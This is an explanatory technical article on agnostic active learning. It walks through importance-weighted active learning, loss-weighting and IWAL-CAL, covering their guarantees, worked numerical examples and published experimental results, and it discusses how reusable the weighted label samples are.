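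That last term can be large. For classes with an infinite star number, such as lines in the plane, a learner may need about 1/ε labels even when ν is zero and the leading term vanishes. Any guarantee that covers those classes must therefore include a term of at least this size. If it is as large as d/ε, it comes to 1,000 queries for d = 10 and ε = 0.01, four times the leading term of 250 at ν = 5%. The leading term would exceed it only when ε falls below ν², or 0.25%.

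Hanneke's theorem is also about the number of queries, not computing time. Even when all the labels are known, finding the candidate with the fewest mistakes can be very slow. Dasgupta notes that this problem is NP-hard for linear separators in high dimensions, so no fast method solves every case unless P equals NP. A learner that guarantees a nearly best candidate for every class will therefore probably run slowly on some classes.

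### Competing with the best possible questions

Mellow learners treat all disputed inputs alike, which can waste queries. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example with N candidates and two sets of inputs. The first set has N inputs, and each candidate labels a different one of them positive and the rest negative. The second has only log₂N inputs, on which each candidate's labels are the binary digits of its number.

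With N = 1,024, querying the ten binary inputs identifies the right candidate if there is one. But the candidates disagree on all 1,034 inputs, so a learner that samples at random from the disagreement region picks a binary input only about once in 100 queries. Nearly all its other queries rule out a single candidate each.

Price and Zhou designed an algorithm that queries informative inputs and still works when no candidate in the class is correct. Each candidate starts with a weight of one. When a candidate predicts a label wrongly, the algorithm multiplies its weight by about 0.82 instead of dropping it. An input is informative if the candidates on each side of the disagreement over its label have a lot of weight. The algorithm draws at random from many informative inputs rather than always querying the most informative one, because the best candidate might be wrong on that input. It also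 limits how much more often any input comes up than it would under the target distribution.

This alone is not enough, as they show with three candidates and eight equally likely inputs:

| | Labels on the eight inputs | Starting weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1111 1111 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Candidate 2 | 1111 0000 | just under 0.1 | 100% |
| Candidate 3 | 0000 1110 | 0.000001 | 12.5% |
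| True labels | 0000 1111 | | |

Nearly all the weight is on the first two candidates, which disagree only about the last four inputs, so the algorithm queries those. Candidate 1 is right on all four and candidate 3 is wrong on one. Candidate 3, the best candidate, therefore loses weight relative to candidate 1, which is much worse. Something similar happened to w\* with the Bayesian learner in the four-group example.

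But candidate 2 loses weight much faster. Once its weight is small compared with candidate 3's, the algorithm starts to query the inputs on which candidates 1 and 3 disagree, and candidate 3 recovers. To make sure this happens in general, Price and Zhou halve the weight of any dominant cluster of similar candidates when choosing queries, so the algorithm keeps testing the favorite against the others.

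The benchmark is m\*, the smallest number of queries with which any method could solve the problem for the given candidates and distribution of inputs. Up to a constant factor, the algorithm needs at most m\* log|H| queries, where |H| is the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, log|H| is about 7. Finding a query strategy that always does substantially better than the log|H| factor is NP-hard.

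The guarantee holds only when ε is at least some constant times ν, so it ensures an error within a constant factor of the best, not arbitrarily close to it. If that constant is one or more, the algorithm could return w in the four-group example, since w's error of 5% is only twice that of w\*. The algorithm also requires the distribution of the inputs and the ability to query any of them. Its running time grows with the number of candidates and inputs, which is manageable for a short list of goals but not for most classes in machine learning.

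### Choosing the slack

Dasgupta tested how well DHM could work with an ideal slack. The inputs came from two bell-shaped distributions in ten dimensions, one for each label. The candidates were linear separators, and the best had an error of 5%. The learner queried fewer than 70 of the 500 inputs it saw. After 50 queries, its error was as low as a passive learner's after about 500 labels.

The active learner did no better than the passive one until the error had fallen to about 8%, because the plausible candidates still disagreed on nearly every input. It saved labels only over the last three percentage points of error reduction.

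In this test, Dasgupta set the slack to the smallest value that kept the best candidate, Δₜ = errₜ(h\*) − errₜ(hₜ). A real learner can't do this because it doesn't know which candidate is best. It has to take its slack from a general bound, which usually makes the slack far larger than necessary, so the learner keeps too many candidates and queries too many inputs.

For example, Beygelzimer and colleagues use this slack in a related method that also weights the labels:

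Δₜ = √((8/t) ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ))

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. With only 100 candidates and δ = 5%, the slack after 500 inputs is 64 percentage points, so the learner would drop almost nothing. Reducing the slack to the 2.5 points that separate w from w\* would take about half a million inputs, whereas the difference reaches three standard deviations after 1,070. Tighter bounds exist, especially for candidates with low error, but Beygelzimer and colleagues named loose bounds as one reason that methods like A² and DHM had "yet to see practical use". They also objected that these methods typically have to go through all the candidates and are hard to adapt to measures of error other than counting mistakes.

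A tester with 100 candidate goals can easily go through them all, but still has to choose a slack. If the slack is too large, the tester queries almost as much as a passive learner would. If it is too small, the tester may drop the best goal after an unlucky run of observations. DHM never reconsiders a dropped candidate, and it would then fill in labels without querying them, even though the best goal might contradict those labels.

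## Importance-weighted active learning: flip a coin, then weight by one over its probability

For each input, DHM either queries the label or fills it in. Importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), which Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced in the paper that also contains the lower bound, instead sets a probability of querying the label. If the learner queries an input that had a one-in-ten chance of being queried, it counts that label ten times. This lets the learner query some inputs less often without under-representing them in its data.

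### The algorithm

Inputs arrive in a stream. A loss function l scores each prediction against the label on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest one, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so a candidate's average loss is its error. For the t-th input, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It receives the input xₜ without its label.
2. It sets a query probability pₜ, based on xₜ and everything it has seen so far.
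3. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability pₜ.
4. On heads, it queries the label yₜ and stores the example with an importance weight of 1/pₜ. On tails, it stores nothing.
5. It refits, choosing the candidate with the lowest total weighted loss on the stored examples.

The algorithm does not specify how to set pₜ, and different rules give different versions of IWAL. Any ordinary learning program that accepts weighted examples can do the refitting.

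Dasgupta's four groups illustrate the effect of the weights. Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are in the small plus group and 25 are minuses in the mixed group. It always queries inputs in the mixed group but queries each input in the small plus group with probability 0.1, so it gets about five labels there. The worse cutoff, w, is wrong on those five, while the best cutoff, w\*, is wrong on the 25 minuses. A learner that counted mistakes without weights would choose w. With weights, each of the five mistakes counts as 10, for a total of 50 against 25, so the learner correctly chooses w\*.

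This works on average, but not every time. The learner has about a one-in-nine chance of querying two or fewer of the 50 inputs. In that case, w's weighted mistakes total at most 20, and w still looks better.

### Two earlier methods

Sugiyama and Bach had both used weights of this kind in 2006. In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama studied regression, in which the learner predicts a number. The learner chooses one distribution and draws all its training inputs from it independently. It then weights the squared error at each input by the target distribution's density there, divided by the chosen distribution's density.

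In one simulation, the true curve was 1 − x + x² + δx³, and the learner fitted a quadratic to 100 noisy points. A quadratic can match the curve exactly only when δ is zero. The table gives the average squared error beyond that of the best quadratic, in thousandths.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.04 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Chosen inputs, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
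| Random inputs, unweighted | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model was right, the weights made the learner somewhat less accurate. But at δ = 0.04, where the curve looks almost the same as at δ = 0, choosing inputs without weighting them was already worse than choosing at random. At δ = 0.5 it was far worse.

Sugiyama's justification covers only approximately correct models, and the paper says it is "no longer valid for totally misspecified models". The method also fixes the input distribution in advance, so the learner can't adapt its queries to the answers.

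Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* covers a family of models that includes logistic regression, and lets the next query depend on the current fit. In simulations with two-dimensional data, three common ways of choosing queries, including uncertainty sampling, did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong answer. Bach's method avoided this. It could also use weights between 1 and the fully corrective ones, because full correction can make estimates very noisy.

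However, when queries depend on earlier answers, Bach proved the result only for a correct model and described the other case as work in progress. The analysis was also asymptotic, so it didn't show how many labels a learner needs. So there was still no proof that an adaptive learner with such weights finds the best candidate when none is correct.

### Why the weights remove the bias

After T inputs, IWAL estimates the loss of a candidate h as

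L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · l(h(xₜ), yₜ)

Here Qₜ is 1 if the coin came up heads and 0 if tails. The sum runs over all T inputs, and those the learner didn't query contribute zero.

Consider a single term, with the input, its label and the whole past held fixed. The probability pₜ is then fixed too, and only the coin is still random. With probability pₜ the term is l/pₜ, and otherwise it is zero. Its expected value is

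pₜ · l/pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · 0 = l

This is the loss the learner would have recorded if it had queried every label. The inputs and labels are drawn at random from the target distribution, so averaging over them gives the candidate's true loss, L(h). The same holds for every term, so L_T(h) is an unbiased estimate of L(h).

This calculation holds even if no candidate is right, but pₜ must be above zero, because otherwise the learner would have to divide by zero. The coin must also be independent of the label, given the input and the past. A tester who flips the coin, observes the system and then discards observations that look uninteresting violates this independence, so the weights no longer correct the bias.

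### Convergence when the probabilities have a floor

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it is almost always zero and occasionally enormous. Suppose the learner queries the t-th input with probability 1/t² if it comes from the small plus group, and with probability 1 otherwise. Every probability is above zero, so the estimates are unbiased. But the probabilities fall so fast that the learner has a 92% chance of never querying the small plus group, in which case it settles on w. The slides *Active Learning* describe IWAL as consistent for all methods that choose p > 0, which is true only if p doesn't shrink too quickly.

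Theorem 1 of Beygelzimer and colleagues rules this out by requiring a floor, p_min, below which the query probability never falls. For any target distribution and any finite class H, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate then satisfies

|L_T(h) − L(h)| ≤ (√2/p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T)

The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows. Since the bound holds for all candidates at once, the true loss of the candidate with the lowest weighted loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the bound. IWAL with a floor is therefore consistent, even if no candidate is correct.

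The usual proofs of such bounds assume independent terms. Here the terms depend on each other, because each query probability can depend on earlier answers. The proof uses a martingale instead, which is the mathematical model of a fair game. A gambler's stakes may depend on past results, but the expected gain from the next round is always zero. The argument goes as follows:

1. Fix a candidate h. In round t, let the "gain" be the weighted loss minus the true loss, (Qₜ/pₜ) · l(h(xₜ), yₜ) − L(h).
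2. By the unbiasedness calculation, the expected gain is zero whatever happened before, so the running total is a martingale.
3. No single gain or loss is larger than 1/p_min.
4. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can stray. After T rounds, the chance that it is more than λ√T/p_min from zero is below 2e^(−λ²/2).
5. Choose λ so that this chance is δ/|H|. The chance that the bound fails for any of the |H| candidates is then at most δ.

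The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. More recent analyses replace the number of candidates with a measure of how much the learner's output depends on its particular data. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, do so for several kinds of adaptive learning, including IWAL on a stream. For the proof, they imagine a pair of examples in each round, with a fair coin flip determining which one the learner gets. The less that can be inferred from the loss about the outcome of that flip, the closer the learner's performance on its own data is to its performance on unseen data.

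### What small probabilities cost

A lower p_min lets the learner skip more inputs, but it gives each answer more weight and makes the estimates noisier. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, Theorem 1 guarantees that every estimate is within five percentage points of the true loss after about 6,600 inputs if p_min is 1, and after about 660,000 if p_min is 0.1.

Beygelzimer and colleagues put the worst-case number of labels at 2/p_min² times that of a passive learner, or 200 times when p_min = 0.1. This factor is the square of the multiplier √2/p_min, because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as much data.

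The factor can be far too high. If the learner queries every input with probability 0.1, it labels a random tenth of the stream, which is passive learning. It needs about ten times as many inputs as a learner that labels everything, but the same number of labels. The true factor is therefore about 1, compared with the theorem's bound of 200.

Part of the gap arises because the factor of 200 allows for the possibility that the learner queries nearly every input. Most of the rest comes from Azuma's inequality, which uses only the largest possible size of each term. For a mistake queried with probability 0.1, the weighted loss is 10 if the coin comes up heads and 0 otherwise. The proof has to allow for swings of size 10 in every round, which would have a variance of about 100. But the value 10 occurs only a tenth of the time, so the actual variance is

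p · (1/p)² − 1 = 1/p − 1

which is 9. In general, the largest value and the variance both grow in proportion to 1/p, whereas the proof behaves as if the variance grew like 1/p².

*Algorithms for Active Learning* (Hsu, 2010) proves a bound that uses the variance. Its main term is proportional to √(1/(p_min T)), so the number of inputs needed for a given precision grows only as 1/p_min. Lowering the floor from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about ten instead of a hundred. Another term, proportional to 1/(p_min T), matters mainly when T is small and a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the estimate.

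Even with the better bound, where the learner uses small query probabilities matters. On the four groups, about 1,070 inputs were enough to separate w from w\* by three standard deviations, 107 of them in the two small groups. The next table shows how many inputs the same separation takes with different query probabilities, and how many queries the learner makes in those groups.

| Query probability, small plus group | Query probability, mixed group | Inputs seen | Queries in the two groups |
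|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,070 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,800 | 108 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7,550 | 415 |

Lowering both probabilities equally only makes the learner take longer to collect its labels. If it lowers only the probability for the small plus group, it needs about four times as many queries, because most of them go to the mixed group and evidence against w remains scarce. Even with poorly chosen probabilities, the weights lead the learner to the right cutoff eventually, but it may need many more queries.

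### Loss-weighting: setting p by how much the candidates differ

Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed a rule that they call loss-weighting. As in DHM, the learner keeps a shrinking set Hₜ of surviving candidates, and drops a candidate when its weighted loss exceeds the lowest by more than the slack Δₜ. It queries a new input with a probability equal to the largest difference in loss between any two survivors f and g, under whichever label y makes the difference largest:

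pₜ = max l(f(xₜ), y) − l(g(xₜ), y), over all f and g in Hₜ and both labels y

For example, suppose each candidate predicts the probability of a positive label, and the loss is the distance between this prediction and the label, which is 0 or 1. If the survivors' predictions for an input range from 0.6 to 0.8, their losses differ by at most 0.2 for either label. So the learner queries the input with probability 0.2 and, if it does, gives it a weight of 5. If the predictions range from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability is 0.8 and the weight is 1.25.

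Loss-weighting needs no minimum query probability. The query probability pₜ is tiny, and the weight huge, only when the surviving hypotheses all have nearly the same loss on that input. When the learner compares two of these hypotheses, it multiplies the difference between their losses by 1/pₜ. This difference is never larger than pₜ, so one example can shift the comparison by at most 1.

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time T:

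- The best candidate, h\*, is still among the survivors.
- The true losses of any two survivors differ by at most 2Δ_{T−1}, so the survivor that the learner returns is at most that much worse than h\*.

The proof applies Azuma's inequality to the difference in loss between two survivors, instead of to the loss of a single candidate. With high probability, the weighted difference is always within the slack Δ_T of the true difference. Since h\* has the lowest true loss, its weighted loss can't exceed the lowest weighted loss by more than the slack, so the learner never drops it. The weighted losses of any two survivors differ by at most the slack, and the estimate of that difference can be off by the same amount, which gives the factor of two.

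Beygelzimer and colleagues describe this as a fallback guarantee. Apart from constants, the learner gets nearly the same bound on its loss as a passive learner that labels all T inputs, and it never makes more than T queries. In the worst case, the weighting therefore makes little difference. But the constants are large. With 100 candidates, reducing the slack to 2.5 percentage points takes half a million inputs, and that guarantees only an excess loss of at most five percentage points.

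The guarantee also depends on the learner returning a surviving candidate. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out that the 2009 analysis doesn't cover a learner that refits over the whole class, as the general algorithm does. A dropped candidate might predict well on inputs where the survivors disagree and badly on inputs where they agree. Since the learner stops querying inputs where the survivors agree, the dropped candidate's mistakes there stop adding to its total, and it can eventually appear better than every survivor.

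### How many queries loss-weighting makes

Theorem 7 bounds the expected number of queries among the first T inputs. With high probability, it is at most

4θK(L\*T + O(√(T ln(|H|T/δ))))

L\* is the lowest true loss of any hypothesis in the class, which under 0–1 loss is the best-in-class error ν. The coefficient θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient that measures differences in loss instead of labels.

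The remaining factor, K, is the "slope asymmetry" of the loss function. It measures how much more a change in the prediction can affect the loss under one label than under the other. Moving from prediction z to z′ changes the loss by some absolute amount under each label, and K is the largest ratio of the larger amount to the smaller over all pairs of predictions. With 0–1 loss, K is 1 because switching the prediction changes the loss by 1 under either label.

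K is infinite for the hinge loss, which many linear classifiers use. These classifiers give each input a score and predict a positive label when the score is positive. The hinge loss is zero for a positive label once the score reaches 1. Raising the score from 1 to 2 therefore leaves the loss unchanged if the label is positive, but increases it if the label is negative. So even if two candidates both have a low loss, the learner can't use that to bound how far apart their scores are.

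The proof requires showing that the surviving hypotheses soon resemble each other. At time t, every survivor has a loss of at most L\* + 2Δₜ₋₁, so its distance from h\* is at most K(2L\* + 2Δₜ₋₁). This distance is the average difference in loss under whichever label makes the difference larger. The disagreement coefficient turns the distance bound into a bound on the spread of the survivors' losses on a typical input, which is the query probability. Summing the bounds on the query probability over T inputs gives the theorem.

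For cutoffs under 0–1 loss, θ is 2 and K is 1. With ν = 2.5%, as in the four-group example, the main term is 4 × 2 × 2.5%, or 20% of the inputs. The learner needs about half that in the example, since the two small groups hold 10% of the inputs.

The term L\*T matches the lower bound, so no general method can avoid it. The other term grows roughly like the square root of T. If some candidate is perfect (L\* is zero), IWAL might therefore need on the order of a thousand labels where a passive learner needs a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding term for DHM grows only like the square of the logarithm of T, which is about 200 for a million inputs. The analysis of loss-weighting covers more kinds of loss, but the savings it guarantees are smaller when L\* is small.

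For other losses, the bound can be vacuous. With logistic loss and scores between −5 and 5, K can be as large as 149. Even if θ is 1, the main term then exceeds the total number of inputs whenever L\* is above 0.17%. *Active Learning with Disagreement Graphs* (Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues, 2019) removed K from the bound without changing how the learner queries. It measured the distance between two candidates as their average difference in loss under the labels that actually occur, instead of under the worse label for each input. *Adaptive Region-Based Active Learning* (2020) uses the same distance.

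Cortes and colleagues also changed the rule for dropping candidates. Their version, IWAL-D, uses a smaller slack for candidates that resemble the current leader, because when two candidates agree on most inputs, the random errors in their estimated losses mostly cancel. If a candidate disagrees with the leader on 10% of the inputs under 0–1 loss, its slack is 55% of the original. The learner can measure this disagreement from unlabeled inputs alone, if it has enough of them.

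Loss-weighting can need fewer labels than passive learning even when K is infinite. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example with squared loss in which most inputs are at the origin and a fraction β are at another point. The candidates are linear functions without a constant term, so they all predict zero at the origin. Loss-weighting never queries there and needs only a fraction β of the labels that passive learning needs.

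### What the learner doesn't find out under 0–1 loss

When the loss only counts mistakes, loss-weighting doesn't need a coin, because every query probability is 0 or 1. If two survivors disagree about an input, one is right and the other wrong whatever the label is, so their losses differ by 1 and the query probability is 1. If all survivors agree, the probability is 0. The learner therefore queries exactly the disputed inputs, as DHM does, and every stored example has a weight of 1. Hsu notes that one of the algorithms in the IWAL paper generalizes a version of CAL for problems in which no candidate is right.

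The unbiasedness calculation fails for individual candidates when a query probability is zero, because the learner doesn't count the mistakes that the survivors share. Comparisons between survivors are still unbiased because those shared mistakes cancel out, as in A² and DHM.

Suppose that in the four-group example, a tenth of the labels in the large plus group were minuses, scattered at random. These make up 4.5% of all inputs. Once all surviving cutoffs lie to the left of that group, they all predict plus there, and the learner stops querying it. From then on, the expected contributions to the estimates are as follows:

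| Cutoff | True error | Mistakes the learner can count |
|---|---|---|
| w\* | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| w | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Difference | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The learner correctly finds that w\* is better by 2.5 percentage points, but it would estimate the error of w\* as 2.5% when it is actually 7%. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because none of it would come from the large plus group. Keeping the query probability above zero everywhere would make the individual estimates unbiased too, but the learner would then make some queries that can't change the ranking of the remaining hypotheses.

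Hsu calls the similar bias from DHM's filled-in labels favorable, since it can only make the best candidate look better relative to the others.

### Experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues first tested loss-weighting on images of handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images of each digit, and reduced each image from 784 numbers to 25. The candidates were linear classifiers with logistic loss. The active learner did about as well on the test images as a passive learner that saw all 2,000 labels, but queried fewer than a third of them.

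The slack in this experiment was much smaller than the theorem requires. The experiment used √(d/t), where d is the dimension, and the more optimistic 1/√t. After 2,000 inputs, these come to about 11 and 2 percentage points. The theorem's formula gives 34 points for a class of only 100 candidates, and there are infinitely many linear classifiers. To simplify tracking the survivors, the learner also enforced only the most recent limit on the loss instead of all the earlier ones. The result therefore shows that the method can work in practice with less caution than its guarantee requires.

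The other version they tested, which they call the bootstrap version, works with any learning program. The learner labels the first tenth of the training data and trains ten decision trees on random resamples of it. These trees stand in for the survivors. For each later input, the query probability is

p = p_min + (1 − p_min) · (largest difference in loss between two trees)

with p_min = 0.1. Under 0–1 loss, this means that the learner always queries an input if any of the trees disagree, and queries it one time in ten if they all agree. The floor gives this version the guarantee of Theorem 1, even if the ten trees represent the plausible candidates badly. For simplicity, the learner never retrained the ten trees, so its query probabilities did not respond to later answers.

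They trained the final decision tree with a program that doesn't accept weights, so they used a method called costing. It keeps each stored example with a probability proportional to its weight, and the program then treats the kept examples as equally important.

On the same digits, the bootstrap version matched passive learning with 65.6% of the labels. It always queries the label when any of its ten trees disagrees with the others, so the high share suggests that the trees disagreed on around 60% of the images. The saving depends on how often all ten agree.

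They then ran the bootstrap version on five standard datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Labels queried | Error, passive | Error, IWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| spambase | 3,221 | 1,380 | 44.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| pima | 538 | 230 | 67.6% | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| letter | 14,000 | 6,000 | 75.0% | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| yeast | 1,000 | 500 | 82.2% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

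IWAL had lower error than the passive learner on two datasets and higher error on three. Most of the differences are small. On spambase and yeast, IWAL made about one more mistake, and its apparently large advantage on pima is about seven test examples. On letter, it made about 48 more mistakes while saving only a quarter of the labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that IWAL had substantially reduced the number of labels in every experiment "with no sacrifice in performance", but the result on letter doesn't quite support that.

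The passive learner in this table had all the labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing the queries helped. On the adult dataset, for example, a passive learner with a random 40% of the labels might also have had an error close to 14.5%.

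## Weighted data that can be reused when the list of candidates changes

Loss-weighting still drops candidates permanently, and its guarantee covers only the survivors. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer et al., 2010) raises three objections to keeping a version space. First, guaranteeing that the learner returns only survivors is computationally difficult for linear classifiers and appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees. Second, one mishap, such as a poor approximation in the learning program, can exclude the best candidate forever. Third, the candidates determine which labels the learner collects, so those labels can mislead anyone who later switches to a different hypothesis class.

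A tester with 100 candidate goals can score all of them, so the computing problem mostly disappears. The other two do not.

### An algorithm that never drops a candidate

Their algorithm, IWAL-CAL, keeps the coin flips and weights of IWAL but compares only two candidates at a time. When the k-th input arrives, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It finds h, the candidate with the lowest weighted error so far in the whole class.
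2. It finds h′, the candidate with the lowest weighted error among those that disagree with h about the new input.
3. It computes the gap between them, G = err(h′) − err(h).
4. It sets the query probability p to 1 if G is at most √b + b, where b = C₀ log k/(k − 1). For larger gaps, p is roughly (1/G² + 1/G) · b.
5. It flips the coin. On heads, it queries the label and stores it with weight 1/p.

At the end, the learner returns the candidate with the lowest weighted error in the whole class.

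When the gap is small, the labels so far barely distinguish h from h′. Since the two disagree on the new input, its label is useful. When the gap is large, the learner can already predict the label with some confidence. Because b shrinks as inputs accumulate, a gap of the same size leads to fewer queries later. If an unlucky sample gives the best candidate a higher estimated error than another, the learner queries fewer of the inputs that would help correct this, but it never stops querying them, and it gives more weight to each one it queries.

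The exact value of p for large gaps is the solution of

G = (c₁/√p − c₁ + 1)√b + (c₂/p − c₂ + 1)b

with c₁ = 5 + 2√2 and c₂ = 5. Suppose C₀ is 10 and the learner has seen 10,000 inputs, so that k = 10,001. Then b is about 0.0092, and the learner always queries when the gap is at most 10.5 percentage points. If G = 0.3, p is about 0.66. The alternative candidate makes 30 percentage points more mistakes, and the learner still queries two times out of three. The rough formula would give 0.13.

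The constants in the equation are needed for the proof. In their experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues set both to 1, which makes a large difference:

| Gap G | p with the proof's constants | p with c₁ = c₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

With 1,000 candidates and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the proof requires C₀ to be above 70, so even C₀ = 10 is too small. With C₀ above 70, the learner would query every input whose gap is 0.3.

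On Dasgupta's four groups, with C₀ = 10 and weighted errors close to the true ones, the learner would query about 78% of new inputs at this point using the proof's constants, and about 45% using the experimental ones. The two small groups make up 10% of the inputs, so most queries go to the large groups, where the gap grows gradually with distance from the best cutoff.

### Guarantees on error and queries

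Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate hₙ chosen after n − 1 inputs satisfies

err(hₙ) ≤ err(h\*) + √(2C₀ log n/(n − 1)) + 2C₀ log n/(n − 1)

for every n. This is roughly the bound for a passive learner that labels every input. With C₀ = 10 and 10,000 inputs, it allows an excess error of about 15 percentage points.

The proof shows that p was at least ½ for every input on which hₙ and the best candidate, h\*, disagree, so no label in that comparison has a weight above 2. Suppose p had been lower for one of those inputs. Then h′ had a much higher weighted error than h. The weighted error of h\* could not have been that high, so h\* must have agreed with h about the input. But hₙ disagrees with h\*, so it agreed with h′ and had at least as high a weighted error as h′. The constants are large enough that hₙ would still have a higher weighted error than h\*, so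 the learner would not have chosen it.

Theorem 3 bounds the expected number of queries among n inputs by

1 + 2θν(n − 1) + O(θ√(C₀ n log n) + θC₀ log³ n)

For cutoffs with ν = 2.5%, the main term is 10% of the inputs, half of what it is for loss-weighting. If some candidate is perfect, the number of queries grows like the square root of n, as with loss-weighting. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are somewhat worse than DHM's.

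Another theorem improves the bound when every candidate with nearly the lowest error also gives nearly the same labels as h\*. The four groups satisfy a strong form of this condition, because the fraction of inputs on which a cutoff disagrees with w\* is never more than three times its excess error. Under this strong form, the number of queries grows roughly like √n even though ν is above zero. The learner eventually has enough data to establish that w is 2.5 points worse than w\*, and it then queries the small groups less often too. With C₀ = 10, however, it queries every input in the small plus group until it has seen about 200,000 inputs, although 1,070 are enough to separate w from w\* by three standard deviations.

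### Experiments and a shortcut for the gap

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the algorithm with J48, a standard program for learning decision trees. To get h′, they took the current tree and changed the label at the leaf that the new input reached. They set C₀ to 8 without tuning it.

The first task was distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, with 4,000 training images. The second used 5,000 training examples from KDDCUP99, a collection of network connections, and the third used all ten digits and 60,000 images. In all three, after a given number of inputs, the active learner had about the same test error as a passive learner that queried every label. Per label queried, it gained almost nothing on the 3s and 5s, a moderate amount on the ten digits and a lot on KDDCUP99. The network data are much less noisy than the 3s and 5s, which fits Theorem 3, where the number of queries rises with ν.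 On the digits, the active learner seemed to need an initial phase of passive learning.

Training a second model to find h′ for every input would be slow. The slides *Active Learning* describe a shortcut based on the weight the new input would need to flip the learner's prediction if it were added to the data with the opposite label. If the learner minimizes weighted mistakes, this weight is the gap times the number of inputs.

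The open-source learning program Vowpal Wabbit estimates this weight from the distance between its prediction and the decision threshold, and from how far one update would move the prediction. According to the source file Vowpal Wabbit's *active.cc*, the query probability also depends on the average loss. With the default C₀ of 8 and a gap of 0.3 after 10,000 inputs, p is about 0.10 if the average loss is 5%, and 0.26 if it is 50%. (The program adds an allowance for uncertainty to the loss before computing p.)

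### Scoring a candidate that was not on the list

The calculation showing that weighted estimates are unbiased does not use the hypothesis class. The original candidates affected which inputs the learner queried, but the weights correct for this no matter which candidate is being scored. If the query probability p was above zero for every input, a tester whose first list proves wrong can keep the stored labels and use them to get an unbiased estimate of the error of a candidate nobody had considered when the labels were collected.

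Suppose the rightmost tenth of the large plus group in Dasgupta's example, 4.5% of all inputs, consists of minuses. No cutoff can label both these and the rest of the group correctly. The learner sees 1,000 inputs, always queries the two small groups and queries everything else with probability 0.1. Someone then adds a candidate that predicts like w\* except that it labels the rightmost tenth negative. The learner has four or five labels from that tenth, each with a weight of 10, so they count as about 45 mistakes for w\* and none for the new candidate. The new candidate's estimated error rate is therefore about 4.5 percentage points lower, which matches the true difference.

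DHM's data could give the opposite result. Once its remaining cutoffs all lie to the left, DHM fills in pluses at the far right end. The new candidate disagrees with all of these labels and is right each time, yet it would look worse than w\* there.

For IWAL-CAL, Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that at least two candidates in the class disagree on every input. A short list of goals can easily violate this, since all of them may predict the same action in many situations. In those situations there is no h′, and a tester who skips them sets p to zero there. The data would then contain nothing about a new goal that differs from the others only in those situations. Querying every situation with at least a small positive probability avoids this.

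The new candidate must also not be based on the labels used to score it. If a tester writes it to explain some surprising observations, it will fit those observations better than new ones, so the tester needs fresh queries to score it fairly.

How precise the comparison is depends on the weights where the candidates disagree. Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper bounds the error of an estimated difference between two fixed candidates by

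√(2Rt/n) + √(2t/n) + Rt/(3n)

Here R is the largest weight on any input where they disagree, and t depends on the required confidence. For 10,000 inputs, 95% confidence and weights of at most 10, t is about 11, and the bound is about 9 percentage points if R is 1 and 20 if R is 10. The weights can grow much larger during a long run. The rough formula with C₀ = 10 gives an input with a gap of 0.5 a weight of about 18 after 10,000 inputs and 145 after 100,000.

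### When a random sample would have been better

Unbiased data can still be less useful than a random sample of the same size. In the example with the extra minuses, the learner makes about 190 queries. A random sample of 190 would contain eight or nine labels from the far right end, about twice as many as the weighted data contains. It would estimate the new candidate's advantage with a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for the weighted data.

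Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that this problem is unavoidable because an active learner saves labels by querying some regions less often, and for any such region, some other learner needs labels from it. They call a sample reusable if a second learner does at least as well with it, on average, as with a random sample of equal size.

One constructed case had four clusters on a line, labeled plus, minus, plus and minus. The two outer clusters each held 1% of the inputs. A linear classifier in Vowpal Wabbit chose the queries, mostly near the boundary between the two large clusters. A more flexible classifier, which could also classify the outer clusters correctly, was trained on the weighted labels. With few labels, it did worse than the same classifier trained on a random sample, but the difference shrank as the number of labels grew.

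Large weights made a classifier less accurate on another artificial dataset, which had two dense clusters surrounded by a sparse ring of outliers. After a stream of 500 inputs, a classifier with curved boundaries had an error of 4.2% when trained on the weighted labels and 2.8% when trained on labels for randomly chosen inputs. After 10,000 inputs, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted the boundary. Van Tulder and Loog found this effect hard to produce on purpose, and it did not appear with two kinds of linear classifier.

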